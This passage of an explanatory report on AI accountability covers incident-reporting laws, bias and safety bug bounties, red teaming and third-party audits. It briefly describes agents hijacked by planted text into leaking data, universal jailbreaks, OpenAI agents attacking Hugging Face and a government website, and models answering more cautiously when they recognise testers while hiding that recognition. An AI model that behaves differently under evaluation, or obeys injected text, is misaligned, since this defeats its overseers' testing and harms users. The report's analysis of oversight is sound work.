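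Brundage and colleagues hoped that experience with voluntary sharing would eventually help governments decide what to require, but governments passed laws before there was much experience to learn from.

| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What developers must report** | Serious incidents, such as deaths, serious harm to health and disruption of critical infrastructure; the code of practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Critical safety incidents, mainly those involving death, injury or catastrophic harm | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California |
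| **Deadline** | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
| **Recipient** | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |

California defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) lists three kinds. The first is a death or injury caused by theft of or tampering with a model's weights, and the second is a death or injury caused by a loss of control over the model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The statute also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk.

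This is why the law did not cover the attack on Hugging Face, as Pho reported. In aviation terms, California mostly requires reports of accidents and not of incidents, such as a cockpit fire that injures nobody, although incidents offer the chance to learn with the least harm. The European code's wording on cybersecurity breaches looks better suited to such an attack. The code's shortest reporting deadlines are two days for disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

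In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had originally opposed (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A reporting duty that covers every rival would solve part of the collective action problem, since no company would be alone in reporting its failures. Scott Singer and colleagues likewise concluded in the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* that California needs to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

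California also exempts the reports from its public-records law. Each year, the Office of Emergency Services will write an anonymised summary of them for the governor and legislature (*What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*). In Europe, officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information they receive. New York's new office will publish yearly reports once the state's law takes effect in January 2027.

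When a failure falls outside these duties, a state can still demand information. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation of OpenAI in September and later subpoenaed the company for information, as Duball reported on 2 October in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. The state had sued by mid-November, and LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reported Bonta's claim that a lack of safeguards had led to the attack. Investigators can learn far more from a subpoena than from a short report. But a company that expects a lawsuit has a reason to disclose less, which is why American aviation protects pilots who report incidents.

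### Confidential sharing

Confidential sharing has progressed much less than the public databases. The closest match to the 2020 proposal is a scheme opened in October 2024 by MITRE, the American non-profit that runs the CVE list. Organisations can report attacks on AI systems, or failures of them, to MITRE, which removes identifying details before sharing the reports with a group of trusted members. Organisations that contribute can be considered for membership, an incentive that a public database cannot offer.

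More than 15 organisations helped set up the scheme, including Microsoft and Intel, but many were banks and security firms that use or protect AI rather than build the most capable models. There appears to be no public count of the reports it has received. The scheme counts as a pilot by this report's standard for uptake.

Leading developers also share some information through the Frontier Model Forum, and in the Paris Call of November 2026 several promised to exchange alerts about serious incidents. This sharing is secret by design, so outsiders can't tell how many failures developers share, and the lack of public evidence does not show that they share few. But a neutral body could publish the number of reports it received each year without identifying anyone, which would show whether developers were reporting to it.

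California's system has two features of the 2020 proposal, private reports and an anonymised summary. Unlike the proposal, it sends the reports to part of a government that can sue the company, and it will show other developers only the summary. If the office receives two reports in a year, it may have to omit nearly all the useful detail to avoid revealing which companies sent them. According to the text on CounselStack, the law allows but does not require developers to report incidents involving less powerful models. Developers would need to trust the state a good deal to volunteer such reports.

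### The channel between the United States and China

In September 2026, the American and Chinese governments agreed to tell each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The White House described a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. China's State Council referred to AI incidents. The two governments also set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November.

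The announcement of the channel does not define an incident or set a deadline for reporting one. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement and argues that the two countries need to get used to talking before a crisis. There is no public sign that either country has used the channel for an incident.

The channel could keep one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, whereas the other schemes are meant to help developers learn from failures. In 2026 OpenAI's agents breached an Australian government website. If they had broken into a Chinese ministry's systems instead, Chinese officials might have suspected the US government, and a prompt explanation could have stopped them from retaliating.

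The federal government could give that explanation only if it already knew what had happened, and no federal law comparable to California's requires developers to report such incidents. California may forward the reports it receives to the federal government, but developers usually have 15 days to file them.

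## Bounties for bias and safety flaws since 2021

In 2020 Brundage and colleagues recommended that developers try offering bounties, which are payments to outsiders who report bias and safety flaws. A developer can stay silent about a failure that only its own staff have seen, but it has less control over one that an outsider finds. Twitter held the first bias bounty in 2021, and hardly any other company has held one since. Bounties for safety flaws have spread further among the leading developers, although most cover only a narrow range of flaws.

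### From software bugs to AI behaviour

Software companies have long paid for reports of security flaws. In a typical bug bounty, the company lists the products that outsiders may test and the rules for testing them. Someone who finds a flaw reports it privately. The company, or a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd that runs the programme for it, then tries to reproduce the flaw and rates its severity. If the flaw is confirmed, the company fixes it and pays the first person who reported it, paying more for more severe flaws.

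Two people proposed something similar for AI in 2018. The law researcher Amit Elazari wanted outsiders to look for "bias bugs", as her slides called them (*The Algorithmic Bug Bounty*, Elazari, 2018). She thought regulation and lawsuits would be inadequate, according to *A Call For Algorithm Bounty Hunters* (Today's General Counsel, 2018).

That August, *Bias Bounty Programs as a Method of Combatting Bias in AI* (Rubinovitz, 2018) suggested starting bias bounties at large companies that already ran security bounties. People who found bias in a product could usually only complain to the press, which paid them nothing and might not lead to a fix. The security programmes showed what companies could afford. An average company on HackerOne paid between $100 and $1,000 per flaw, and Google paid out $3 million in 2016.

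Rubinovitz expected many false reports and thought companies would be reluctant to hire people to check them. If companies would not set up bounties, governments could require them, most easily for software that governments use. Each company would define bias according to its own values. This avoids a long argument about definitions, but it lets a company refuse to pay for reports of a bias it would rather not admit.

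Bug bounties fit AI poorly, even when a company is willing to run one. The Twitter engineer Kyra Yee pointed out in Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes* (2021) that a security tester either gets into a system or doesn't, whereas people disagree about what is harmful or fair. There was also no agreed scale for rating the severity of harms. Rumman Chowdhury, who led Yee's team, told Tech Brew for *Twitter just led the first-ever "bug bounty" for AI bias* (2021) that researchers had done good work on classifying harms but very little on assigning each a value.

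Bias is also harder to fix than a security hole. A programmer can often close a security hole by changing a few lines of code, but a model's bias may come from its training data, so the developer may have to collect new data and retrain the model. Brundage and colleagues thought a bounty could still be worth paying when there was no ready fix, because the company could at least warn its users.

### Twitter's image-cropping contest

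Twitter cropped photographs for previews with a program trained on records of where people's eyes went first in a picture. The program kept the part it predicted people would look at. In September 2020 a doctoral student, Colin Madland, posted examples in which it favoured his white face over a Black colleague's, and many other users ran tests. Twitter's researchers confirmed that the program tended to favour white people over Black people, and women over men. In May 2021 the company published their study and partly stopped using the program.

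Chowdhury's team then had about four weeks to organise a public contest on the same program. Twitter (2021) announced that anyone with a HackerOne account could enter between 30 July and 6 August. Entrants received the model and the cropping code and had to find harms beyond those in Twitter's study. They submitted a written explanation, code that reproduced the harm and a proposed score for their own entry.

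*The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025) describes how entries were scored. Each entry first received points for the type of harm. Stereotypes, demeaning results and under-representation earned more than damage to someone's reputation, mental health or income. Harms from ordinary photographs earned more than harms that required a doctored image. Four judges then multiplied the points by factors such as severity, the number of people affected and the strength of the evidence. A harm that involved several aspects of identity, such as race and disability, also scored higher.

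The factor for the number of people affected caused the most trouble. If two harms each started with 20 points and the judges doubled one score because that harm affected far more people, it would end with 40 points to the other's 20, even if both did the same damage to each person. Sasha Costanza-Chock of the Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign group, told Tech Brew that this weighting would discourage people from looking for harms to small groups, such as trans people. A company with few engineers might reasonably repair the most widespread harm first, but that less obviously justifies awarding prizes in the same order.

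About 30 entries arrived, most of them in the final hours, and Twitter's team had less than two days to grade them. The first prize of $3,500 went to Bogdan Kulynych, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, who showed that the image-cropping algorithm favored young, slim and light-skinned faces. Other winners found that it rarely kept people in wheelchairs in the crop, favored emojis with lighter skin and was more likely to show English text than Arabic in memes. The Next Web's *Twitter’s image-cropping algorithm marginalizes elderly, disabled, and Arabic* (2021) also reported a bias against older people. Four smaller prizes brought the total to $7,000.

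The judges and Twitter's staff disagreed about several entries, and the team created a category of honourable mentions for important findings that had scored too low. The scoring system evidently left out something its designers valued. Twitter didn't publish the winners' scores, which made it harder for other organisations to learn from the system or improve it.

Critics also thought that Twitter had chosen an easy target. The program's faults were already public, its code was open and the company had partly withdrawn it. Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch praised the experiment but called the program "relatively unimportant", since the algorithms for ranking users' timelines and targeting advertisements stayed closed. Trying a new method on something low-risk first was sensible, but the criticism became stronger when no second contest followed.

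Chowdhury had hoped to turn the contest into a permanent programme, though Twitter's rules called it a "one-off challenge". In November 2022, days after Elon Musk took over, the company cut her team. Gizmodo found posts from about half a dozen members who said they had lost their jobs, and Fortune (2023) described the decision as part of industry-wide cuts to AI ethics teams. The layoffs explain why Twitter held no contest after 2022, but not why it held none in the 15 months between the first contest and the layoffs.

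The publicity may have mattered too. NBC News headlined its report "Twitter’s racist algorithm is also ageist, ableist and Islamophobic". If only one company invites this scrutiny, it gets all the bad press, even though its rivals' unexamined products may be no better.

RetailWire's *Companies place ‘bias bounties’ on AI algorithms* (2021) reported a prediction by the research firm Forrester that at least five large companies would introduce bias bounties in 2022. When Kucenko and colleagues searched in November 2024, Twitter was still the only company they could find that had held one for its own AI tool. They searched only in English and could not count private programmes. Bugcrowd has sold private bias testing to companies and government agencies since 2024, so other companies may have paid for bias reports without announcing it.

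### Bias bounties by non-profits and the Pentagon

Non-profits and the US Defense Department organised the later public contests. Chowdhury and Jutta Williams, who had run Twitter's contest together, founded Bias Buccaneers. Chowdhury later led Humane Intelligence.

| Organiser | Task | Total prizes | Who could enter | Could entrants publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 2021 | Find harms in an image-cropping program | $7,000 | Anyone with a HackerOne account | Yes, after a set delay |
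| Bias Buccaneers, 2022 | Build a program that labels faces by skin tone, gender and age | $16,000 | Apparently anyone | Yes, after a set delay |
| Defense Department, 2024 | Find bias in an open-source chatbot | $24,000 | The American public | Unclear |
| Humane Intelligence, first three sets, 2024–2025 | Mostly build or improve models and datasets | About $10,000 a set | The public; adults only in one set | Unclear |

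These prizes add up to about $77,000 over four years, roughly a fortieth of what Google paid in security bounties in 2016 alone.

Only Twitter and the Defense Department asked people to find faults in an existing system. Bias Buccaneers gave entrants 15,000 artificial faces and rewarded the program that labelled them most accurately and evenly. This may produce better tools for detecting bias, but it doesn't give outsiders a way to check what a company has already released. Bias Buccaneers said in OECD OPSI's *Algorithmic Bias Bounties* that it had informal commitments for at least two more bounties in 2023. Kucenko and colleagues found no later contests and no published results from the first, and the group's website had gone offline.

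The Defense Department's contest is the best documented of these, because its winner wrote about it. According to Nextgov's *Pentagon’s new bug bounty seeks to find bias in AI systems* (2024), the organisers defined bias in legal terms, as a disproportionate impact on a group that federal law protects. The first 35 people to submit five valid findings qualified for a final round. The top three won $9,000, $5,000 and $2,000, and the others who qualified received $250 each.

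Keith Hoodlet won with 150 findings. He reported in securingdev's *Hacking AI Bias while Hacking Human Bias* that the chatbot discriminated against pregnant women, assumed that senior officers were men and favoured companies led by men with English names. In one test it picked the same three people out of five ten times in a row. He put the odds of this happening by chance at under 0.06%, but they would be one in a billion if all ten possible trios were equally likely. A chatbot can repeat a fair choice as easily as an unfair one, so the more important part of his method was to keep most details constant and see whether changing one changed the answer.

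Even a legal definition did not settle what counted as bias. Hoodlet wrote that reviewers rejected answers saying that women were "likely" to look after the home, because the wording was tentative. The client overruled other findings without explaining why, and the organisers changed some rules between rounds. Hoodlet was grateful to the organisers for trying something new, but when they met afterwards he urged them to communicate better next time. The department had promised a second contest soon after the first, but Kucenko and colleagues found no sign of one.

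Humane Intelligence's bounty programme has lasted the longest. In 2024, with support from Google.org, the organisation announced the first of ten bounties planned over a year. By December 2025 it had completed four sets of challenges, on chatbot errors, disguised extremist images, choosing sites for tree planting and making video calls easier for neurodivergent people. Six names appear in more than one set of winners listed in Humane Intelligence's *Bias Bounty*, which suggests a small group of regular entrants. Most winners whose backgrounds Kucenko and colleagues could trace had technical training, although some levels required no code. The organisation has since announced a move to Zindi, a data-science platform with users in more than 185 countries, partly to lower its costs and standardise the scoring.

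Globus-Harris and colleagues, whose work Kucenko and colleagues summarise, designed a scheme that avoids most arguments over severity and repair. A participant must identify a group of people for whom a model works badly and submit a better model for that group. The organiser tests the new model on data the participant has not seen and, if it does perform better for the group, uses it for them from then on.

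The payment can depend on how large the group is and how much its error rate falls. If a group makes up 10% of the data and its error rate falls from 30% to 10%, the overall error rate falls by 2 percentage points. An organiser that paid $1,000 a point would owe $2,000. The overall error rate can't fall below zero, so the organiser would pay at most $15,000 for a model that starts with a 15% error rate. In a trial with 83 students in 36 teams, those who combined their own analysis with automated searches did best.

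This scheme also pays less for finding errors that affect small groups, and it cannot correct for people who are missing from the data. It suits programs that make predictions, which are either right or wrong, but it is much harder to score a chatbot asked to write a job advertisement.

### Companies' safety bounties

OpenAI started with an ordinary security bounty in April 2023, offering $200 to $20,000 through Bugcrowd for flaws in its products (OpenAI, 2023). According to SC Media, it rewarded 14 reports on the first day, paying an average of $1,287.50. The total, about $18,000, was more than twice Twitter's entire prize fund.

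The programme excluded problems with the content of model outputs, including jailbreaks, which are ways of bypassing a model's safeguards. OpenAI explained, in a statement quoted by TechTarget, that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". It asked people to report these issues through a separate form, without payment. OpenAI's explanation was a reasonable description of the technical problem, but the exclusion left out the kind of flaw for which Brundage and colleagues had proposed safety bounties.

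Anthropic began paying for some of these flaws in August 2024. It invited testers through HackerOne and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak in areas such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. A universal jailbreak works across many dangerous questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to get GPT-5 to answer ten questions about biology and chemistry with one universal jailbreak. A team that needed several jailbreaks could win $10,000.

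Using ten fixed questions leaves the judges little room to disagree and tests whether a particular safeguard holds. But a jailbreak that works on only nine questions would miss the main prize, even though nine dangerous answers could still do harm. OpenAI reserved the right to pay smaller amounts for partial successes.

In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty that covers more kinds of harm. It pays, for example, for reports of attacks in which planted text takes over a user's AI agent and makes it leak private information. The attack must work at least half the time, so one that works 40% of the time would not qualify, even though three independent attempts would succeed at least once 78% of the time. Other categories, such as leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information and evasion of account bans, mainly protect the company.

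| Programme | What it pays for | Top reward | Who may enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security, 2023 | Security flaws, excluding model behaviour | $20,000 | The public |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Universal jailbreaks on dangerous subjects | $15,000 | Invited testers |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Universal jailbreaks of newer safeguards | $25,000 | Invited testers |
| OpenAI biology, 2025 | Universal jailbreaks of GPT-5 | $25,000 | Accepted applicants |
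| Google AI products, 2025 | Security flaws and some abuse, excluding jailbreaks | $20,000 before bonuses | The public |
| Microsoft Copilot, 2025 | Security flaws | $30,000 | The public |
| OpenAI safety, 2026 | Harmful acts by agents, leaks of company information and account abuse, excluding most jailbreaks | Not given in the announcement | The public |

Google excluded jailbreaks and harmful content from its bounties, giving much the same reason as OpenAI had in 2023. It said that fixing these problems takes long-term work across several teams, so it wanted users to report them through its products.

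The bounty programmes open to the public mostly cover security flaws, and those that pay people for getting dangerous answers from a model mostly choose their testers. None of them would have found the failure behind the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, because outsiders cannot test a model before the company gives them access.

### Invitations, secrecy and unpaid work

A company that runs its own bounty decides who may look for flaws, which flaws count and often what the finders may say about them. Companies have good reasons for some of this control. They don't want to pay strangers to practise extracting advice on biological weapons, and they don't want working jailbreaks published.

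Anthropic's experience suggests that invitation-only testing can miss weaknesses that the public finds quickly. In an early trial of its new safeguards, 183 testers found no universal jailbreak. In February 2025 Anthropic opened a later version to anyone for about a week, and four people got through all eight levels of the challenge. The company paid them $55,000 in total. The comparison isn't exact, because it had changed the safeguards in between so that the model refused fewer harmless questions.

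OpenAI's biology bounty put prompts, answers and findings under a non-disclosure agreement, and secrecy that broad is harder to defend. OpenAI could keep the jailbreaks secret and still publish how many people took part, how many succeeded and whether it had repaired the weakness. Without this information, outsiders learn little about whether the model is safe.

The platforms may not correct this. Kenway, François and colleagues found in *Bug Bounties For Algorithmic Harms?*, a report for the Algorithmic Justice League, that bounty platforms' business models tend to make them favour the companies that pay them, including when they decide whether a report may become public. But platforms also have experience in handling submissions and settling disputes, which a company new to bounties would lack.

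Kenway and colleagues also described many bounties as outsourcing, with workers' pay ranging "from nothing to uncertain to incomplete". Chowdhury herself told Tech Brew that companies often get free labour when users expose problems in their systems. The users who first exposed the cropping program's bias received no reward, and about 25 entrants won nothing. If 30 people spent 20 hours each, Twitter got 600 hours of work for less than $12 an hour. Companies reply that a bounty pays for results and that nobody has to enter. A contract that paid testers for their time would be fairer, and it would also pay for careful searches that find nothing, which are useful evidence too.

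Some critics object to company control of bounties. In a workshop that Kucenko and colleagues describe, queer participants worried that reporting a bias could expose private information, including their sexuality, and that a company could ignore what they found. The organisers concluded that bounties could not be effective unless the affected communities owned them. Community groups could then choose more important targets than a cropping program, but they would still need access to the system, and only the company could fix it.

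Tech Monitor reported a more modest suggestion, that an organisation should announce before a contest what it can change and how long this will take. Entrants would then know whether the flaws they found were likely to be fixed.

### Legal protection and shared reports

People who test AI without an invitation may break a company's terms of service. Elazari's slides quoted Facebook's rules against collecting information automatically and creating accounts with false details. A researcher testing whether a site treats men and women differently may need to do both. Kenway and colleagues thought such researchers badly needed more protection.

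*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed two promises for AI companies. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue people who tested its models in good faith and followed its rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not suspend their accounts for this testing. The technical promise matters because someone testing a safeguard has to ask forbidden questions, and the company's software may block the account before anyone learns why they were asked.

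One objection is that criminals would claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues suggested that independent bodies such as universities could vet people for access, or that companies could offer a proper appeal after a suspension. The protection would also come with conditions few criminals would accept, such as reporting a flaw privately and not using it to harm anyone. However, a company's promise cannot stop a prosecutor or another company from taking action.

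A year later, in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre, Klyman and colleagues proposed a standard form for reporting flaws and said developers should accept reports about a much wider range of problems than most bounties cover. They also proposed a coordination centre that would pass each report to every company the flaw might affect. A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, but someone who reports it under a non-disclosure agreement can warn only the company that paid.

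This resembles the list of numbered security flaws that inspired the AI Incident Database, with private warnings added. Telling many companies about an unrepaired flaw makes a leak more likely, so a centre would probably have to send the most dangerous details to fewer people.

### Why companies chose safety bounties

Companies' incentives are part of the explanation. Kayser-Bril argued that security bounties pay better because companies have clear financial and legal reasons to fix security flaws, whereas biased algorithms often harm people who aren't paying customers, and regulators rarely enforce the rules. A hijacked AI agent that leaks a customer's emails directly threatens the company's sales. Official bodies in Britain and the United States have recommended bias bounties, but recommendations do little to change those incentives.

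Safety bounties also had a more secure place within companies than bias bounties did. OpenAI's safety and security teams handle reports together and can pass them to each other. Twitter kept its bias contest separate from its security bounty, so the contest depended on an ethics team that new management could dismiss within a week.

It is less clear that safety flaws are inherently easier to judge than bias. OpenAI made them easier to judge by choosing ten questions or requiring an attack to work half the time, and Globus-Harris and colleagues showed that an organiser can set similarly clear tests for some kinds of bias. There have been too few bias bounties to tell how much each explanation matters.

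Bias and safety programmes may also differ less than their names suggest, because companies rarely pay for ordinary bad behaviour of either kind. Under its 2026 rules, OpenAI may reward a flaw outside the listed categories if it leads directly to harm and has a discrete fix. Someone who found that ChatGPT ranked job applicants by sex could probably show the harm. But if the bias came from the training data, it might have no discrete fix and so not qualify for payment.

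## Red teaming and third-party audits

The April 2020 report also recommended red teaming and third-party audits. Both can start before a model is released, whereas bounty hunters can usually test it only afterwards. Red teaming has since become routine at most leading developers. Outside organisations also test many new models, but audits of whole companies have hardly begun.

### What each method can find

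A red team looks for flaws in a system by taking an attacker's point of view. If a developer claims that its chatbot will not help anyone write malicious software, the team would try disguised requests and long, misleading conversations until the chatbot helped. The team may consist of the developer's staff, outsiders or both. An outside tester might instead switch off the model's safeguards, give it 100 hacking tasks and count how many it completed.

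A third-party auditor would investigate the company as well as the chatbot. With access to non-public records, the auditor could check whether the company had run its safety tests as described, whether managers had followed their own rules when they approved the release, and whether employees were using a less restricted version of the model. A developer could fail an audit even if its chatbot passed every outside test, for example because thieves could easily copy the model's weights.

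People often call all of these "audits", and some well-known AI audits were really outside tests.

### The 2020 proposals

A growing number of companies had red teams in 2020, but few AI developers had experts in the relevant kinds of attack. Brundage and colleagues asked developers to run red-teaming exercises and share their methods. They also suggested a community of red-teamers from different companies who would concentrate on one kind of system. Small companies could then share the cost of a good team, and members would spot weaknesses common to several companies' products. But rivals would need a way to protect their trade secrets, and a community that relied on the same few methods could miss the same flaws at every company.

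The group asked only for a task force to study audits, but it described four forms they could take. An independent body with government backing and the power to punish developers could audit them. Government agencies could run the whole process. Private experts could conduct the audits, as one organisation or several. Or a company could audit itself and publish some of the results, which would be simple to arrange but would let the company decide what outsiders saw.

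Private audits could be part of a "regulatory market", in which a government sets the result it wants and private organisations compete to design and carry out the checks. A government might, for example, set a maximum rate of serious accidents for self-driving cars and let manufacturers choose among approved auditors, each with its own tests. Competition could make the tests cheaper and keep them up to date. But manufacturers might choose the auditor that demanded least, so the government would have to monitor accident rates and withdraw approval from auditors whose clients exceeded the maximum. Such monitoring would work badly for rare disasters, because an auditor could be careless for years before one happened. Brundage and colleagues wanted private audits, whatever their form, to complement government regulation.

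### Early evidence that scrutiny changes products

Facial analysis provided some of the best early evidence that outside scrutiny can improve AI products. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published tests of three companies' programs that classify faces by gender. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the tests more than a year after the original measurements and added two companies. The table shows how often each program misclassified darker-skinned women.

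| Company | Error rate in 2017 | Error rate in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies in the first study had released new versions, and their error rates for this group had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which had not received the publicity, did about as badly as the others had in 2017. This suggests the publicity caused much of the improvement. The comparison is inconclusive because nobody knows how Amazon and Kairos would have scored in 2017, and the three companies may have improved most on the kind of photographs in the test.

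The researchers tested from outside the companies, using only services sold to customers. Their testing produced a simple, embarrassing number that a company could reduce by retraining one program. Few findings about a general-purpose model are so easy to act on. Miranda Bogen, who once led responsible-AI work at Meta, doubts that outside testing alone will make the most capable models safe, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

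Auditors inside a company can act earlier, while developers can still change a system easily. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart et al., 2020) divides an internal audit into five stages. The auditors first compare the planned product with the company's principles and consider whom it might harm. They then map who is building it and who makes the decisions. Third, they collect documents such as model cards and datasheets. Next they test the system, including by attacking it. Finally, they weigh the remaining risks and recommend changes. The process leaves records that an outside auditor could check later, but the internal auditors still depend on the company for their jobs.

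### Red teaming becomes routine

OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts to look for dangers in GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. Their fields included cybersecurity, biological risk and international security, according to the model's system card. Four months later, the White House commitments included red teaming. Developers now regularly publish red-teaming results in system cards. Specialist organisations such as FAR.AI, Gray Swan and Haize Labs also test how well companies' safeguards resist attack.

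*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that red teaming depended heavily on the testers' skill and often lacked rigour. Companies and evaluators rarely published a detailed account of which attackers they considered and what those attackers might do, so readers cannot tell whether a red team that found nothing was looking in the right place. The sharing of methods that the 2020 report called for has therefore advanced less than red teaming itself.

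Even a skilled red team can show that a model has flaws but cannot prove that it has none. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one in 10,000 requests of a certain kind. A team that makes 5,000 such requests has about a 61% chance of seeing no dangerous answer. If the public makes a million such requests each day, the model will give about 100 dangerous answers a day.

### Outside testing since GPT-4

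GPT-4 was also an early case of outside testing for extreme risks. OpenAI let the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, test whether the model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The testers found early versions ineffective at these tasks, but they could not fine-tune the model and did not have the final version. Their team later became METR. Apollo Research, founded in London in 2023, tests whether models deceive people.

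In late 2023 the British and American governments announced testing institutes, now called the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both have tested OpenAI and Anthropic models before release, and Brundage and colleagues report that the institutes found safety problems that the developers then fixed. Such fixes are better evidence that testing matters than a mention in a system card, which may show only that someone ran a test.

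By January 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had continuing relationships with outside testers and had tested each other's models. Google DeepMind used outside testers but disclosed less about them, while Meta, Mistral and xAI were less consistent.

Most testers had little more access than an ordinary customer, who can send a model questions and read its answers. A few saw models before release, but rarely by more than a few weeks. Some had only days for the whole assessment, whereas certifying an aircraft takes months. In the best cases, testers also received a version without the usual refusals, some of the model's written reasoning and a few internal documents. They rarely, if ever, saw the training data or the model's internal workings.

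Some companies also limited testers' requests so tightly that work became very slow, or updated a model during a test, which made the earlier results useless. Companies often would not promise to keep the test questions out of future training, which could spoil the questions for later tests.

Private contracts governed testers' right to publish, and outsiders seldom saw the terms. Developers could influence when a test took place, what it covered and what the testers could say about it. Google DeepMind's reports often mentioned outside testers without naming them. OpenAI was more open and published extracts from its testing agreements. METR found a useful compromise when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. It read the full version and then said publicly whether the deletions in the published version were reasonable.

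More time and better access would not solve every problem, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a tester. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment in which Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, gave models the same tasks but changed who the user appeared to be. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI laboratory. The effects were small on average, but they were harder to detect in newer models, which no longer revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user.

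Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that testers need to observe models without the models detecting it. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replied that samples of ordinary use do not reveal new problems before they happen. Testing and sampling ordinary use each make up for a weakness in the other, so a careful evaluator would want both, but only the company can supply records of ordinary use.

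### What a full audit needs

*Frontier AI Auditing* describes how an outside body could examine a whole company. It defines an audit as checking a developer's claims about safety and security and judging its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both require secure access to non-public information. Brundage and colleagues concluded that no audit had yet fully met this definition. Some of them work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that could gain from more demand for audits, but they were also criticising their own field.

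They warn that an audit can be right about the product it examines and still mislead people about the company. The company may have riskier models that it uses only internally. It may change the product after the audit, for example by letting a chatbot browse the web or loosening a filter. Parts that are safe separately can also be dangerous together, as when someone splits a harmful task into innocent-looking requests and sends them from several accounts. A company can also protect its public service but leave its research computers exposed, and a thief who copies the model from there can run it without safeguards.

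Auditors should therefore look at the models, the computing hardware and how the company makes decisions. The paper lists four groups of risks to cover: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, theft or sabotage, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. California's and New York's laws do not include the last group, so an auditor who checked only for compliance with them would leave it out.

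The auditors should choose their own methods and be free to widen an investigation when they find something unexpected. Companies should be able to correct factual errors in a draft, but not to negotiate the conclusions. The board would receive the full report, and the public would receive a summary with a statement from the auditor that it was fair. Because developers change their systems often, auditors should specify in each report which changes would make its conclusions out of date.

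### The four assurance levels

A favourable audit can mean very different things depending on how much the auditors checked for themselves, so Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels.

| Level | Length | Main evidence | What auditors could still miss | Feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Usually a few weeks | Tests of one system, some internal documents and the company's own statements | Practices that differ from the documents, undisclosed systems and deliberate concealment | Already |
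| 2, moderate | Months | Deeper access to key systems, internal records, interviews across the company and repeats of some company tests | Problems in areas they did not sample, hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring and the right to examine anything | Deception that also defeats the monitoring | Possibly early 2027 |
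| 4, very high | Continuous | Hardware checks, inspections at short notice and several independent teams | Entirely new ways to cheat and tampering in the supply of chips | Possibly late 2027 |

Suppose a company claims that it has trained no model above an agreed size. At level 1, the auditors would largely take its word. At level 2, they would read a sample of records and question staff, which should expose carelessness but might not expose a well-kept secret. At level 3, they would compare the company's declared projects with continuous records of its computing power, and a large hidden training run would show up as unexplained use. At level 4, they would also check the hardware in case someone had forged those records. A level 4 audit could help the United States and China verify an agreement between them.

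The last two dates in the table depend on large investments beginning soon. The paper recommends level 1 as a minimum for all developers who are within about a year of the state of the art, and level 2 as a near-term goal for those closest to it.

It also places the best existing work at level 1, and counts METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first examples. Calling a level 1 assessment an audit may be generous, since some other industries would not. In October 2026 METR published a review of OpenAI's internal monitoring of AI agents, for which outside researchers had unusually deep access.

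### AVERI

Brundage, who had left OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he described it as a nonprofit think tank trying to make outside audits effective and universal. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) summarised its main idea as not allowing AI companies to grade their own homework. The 2020 report had recommended that a task force do similar work.

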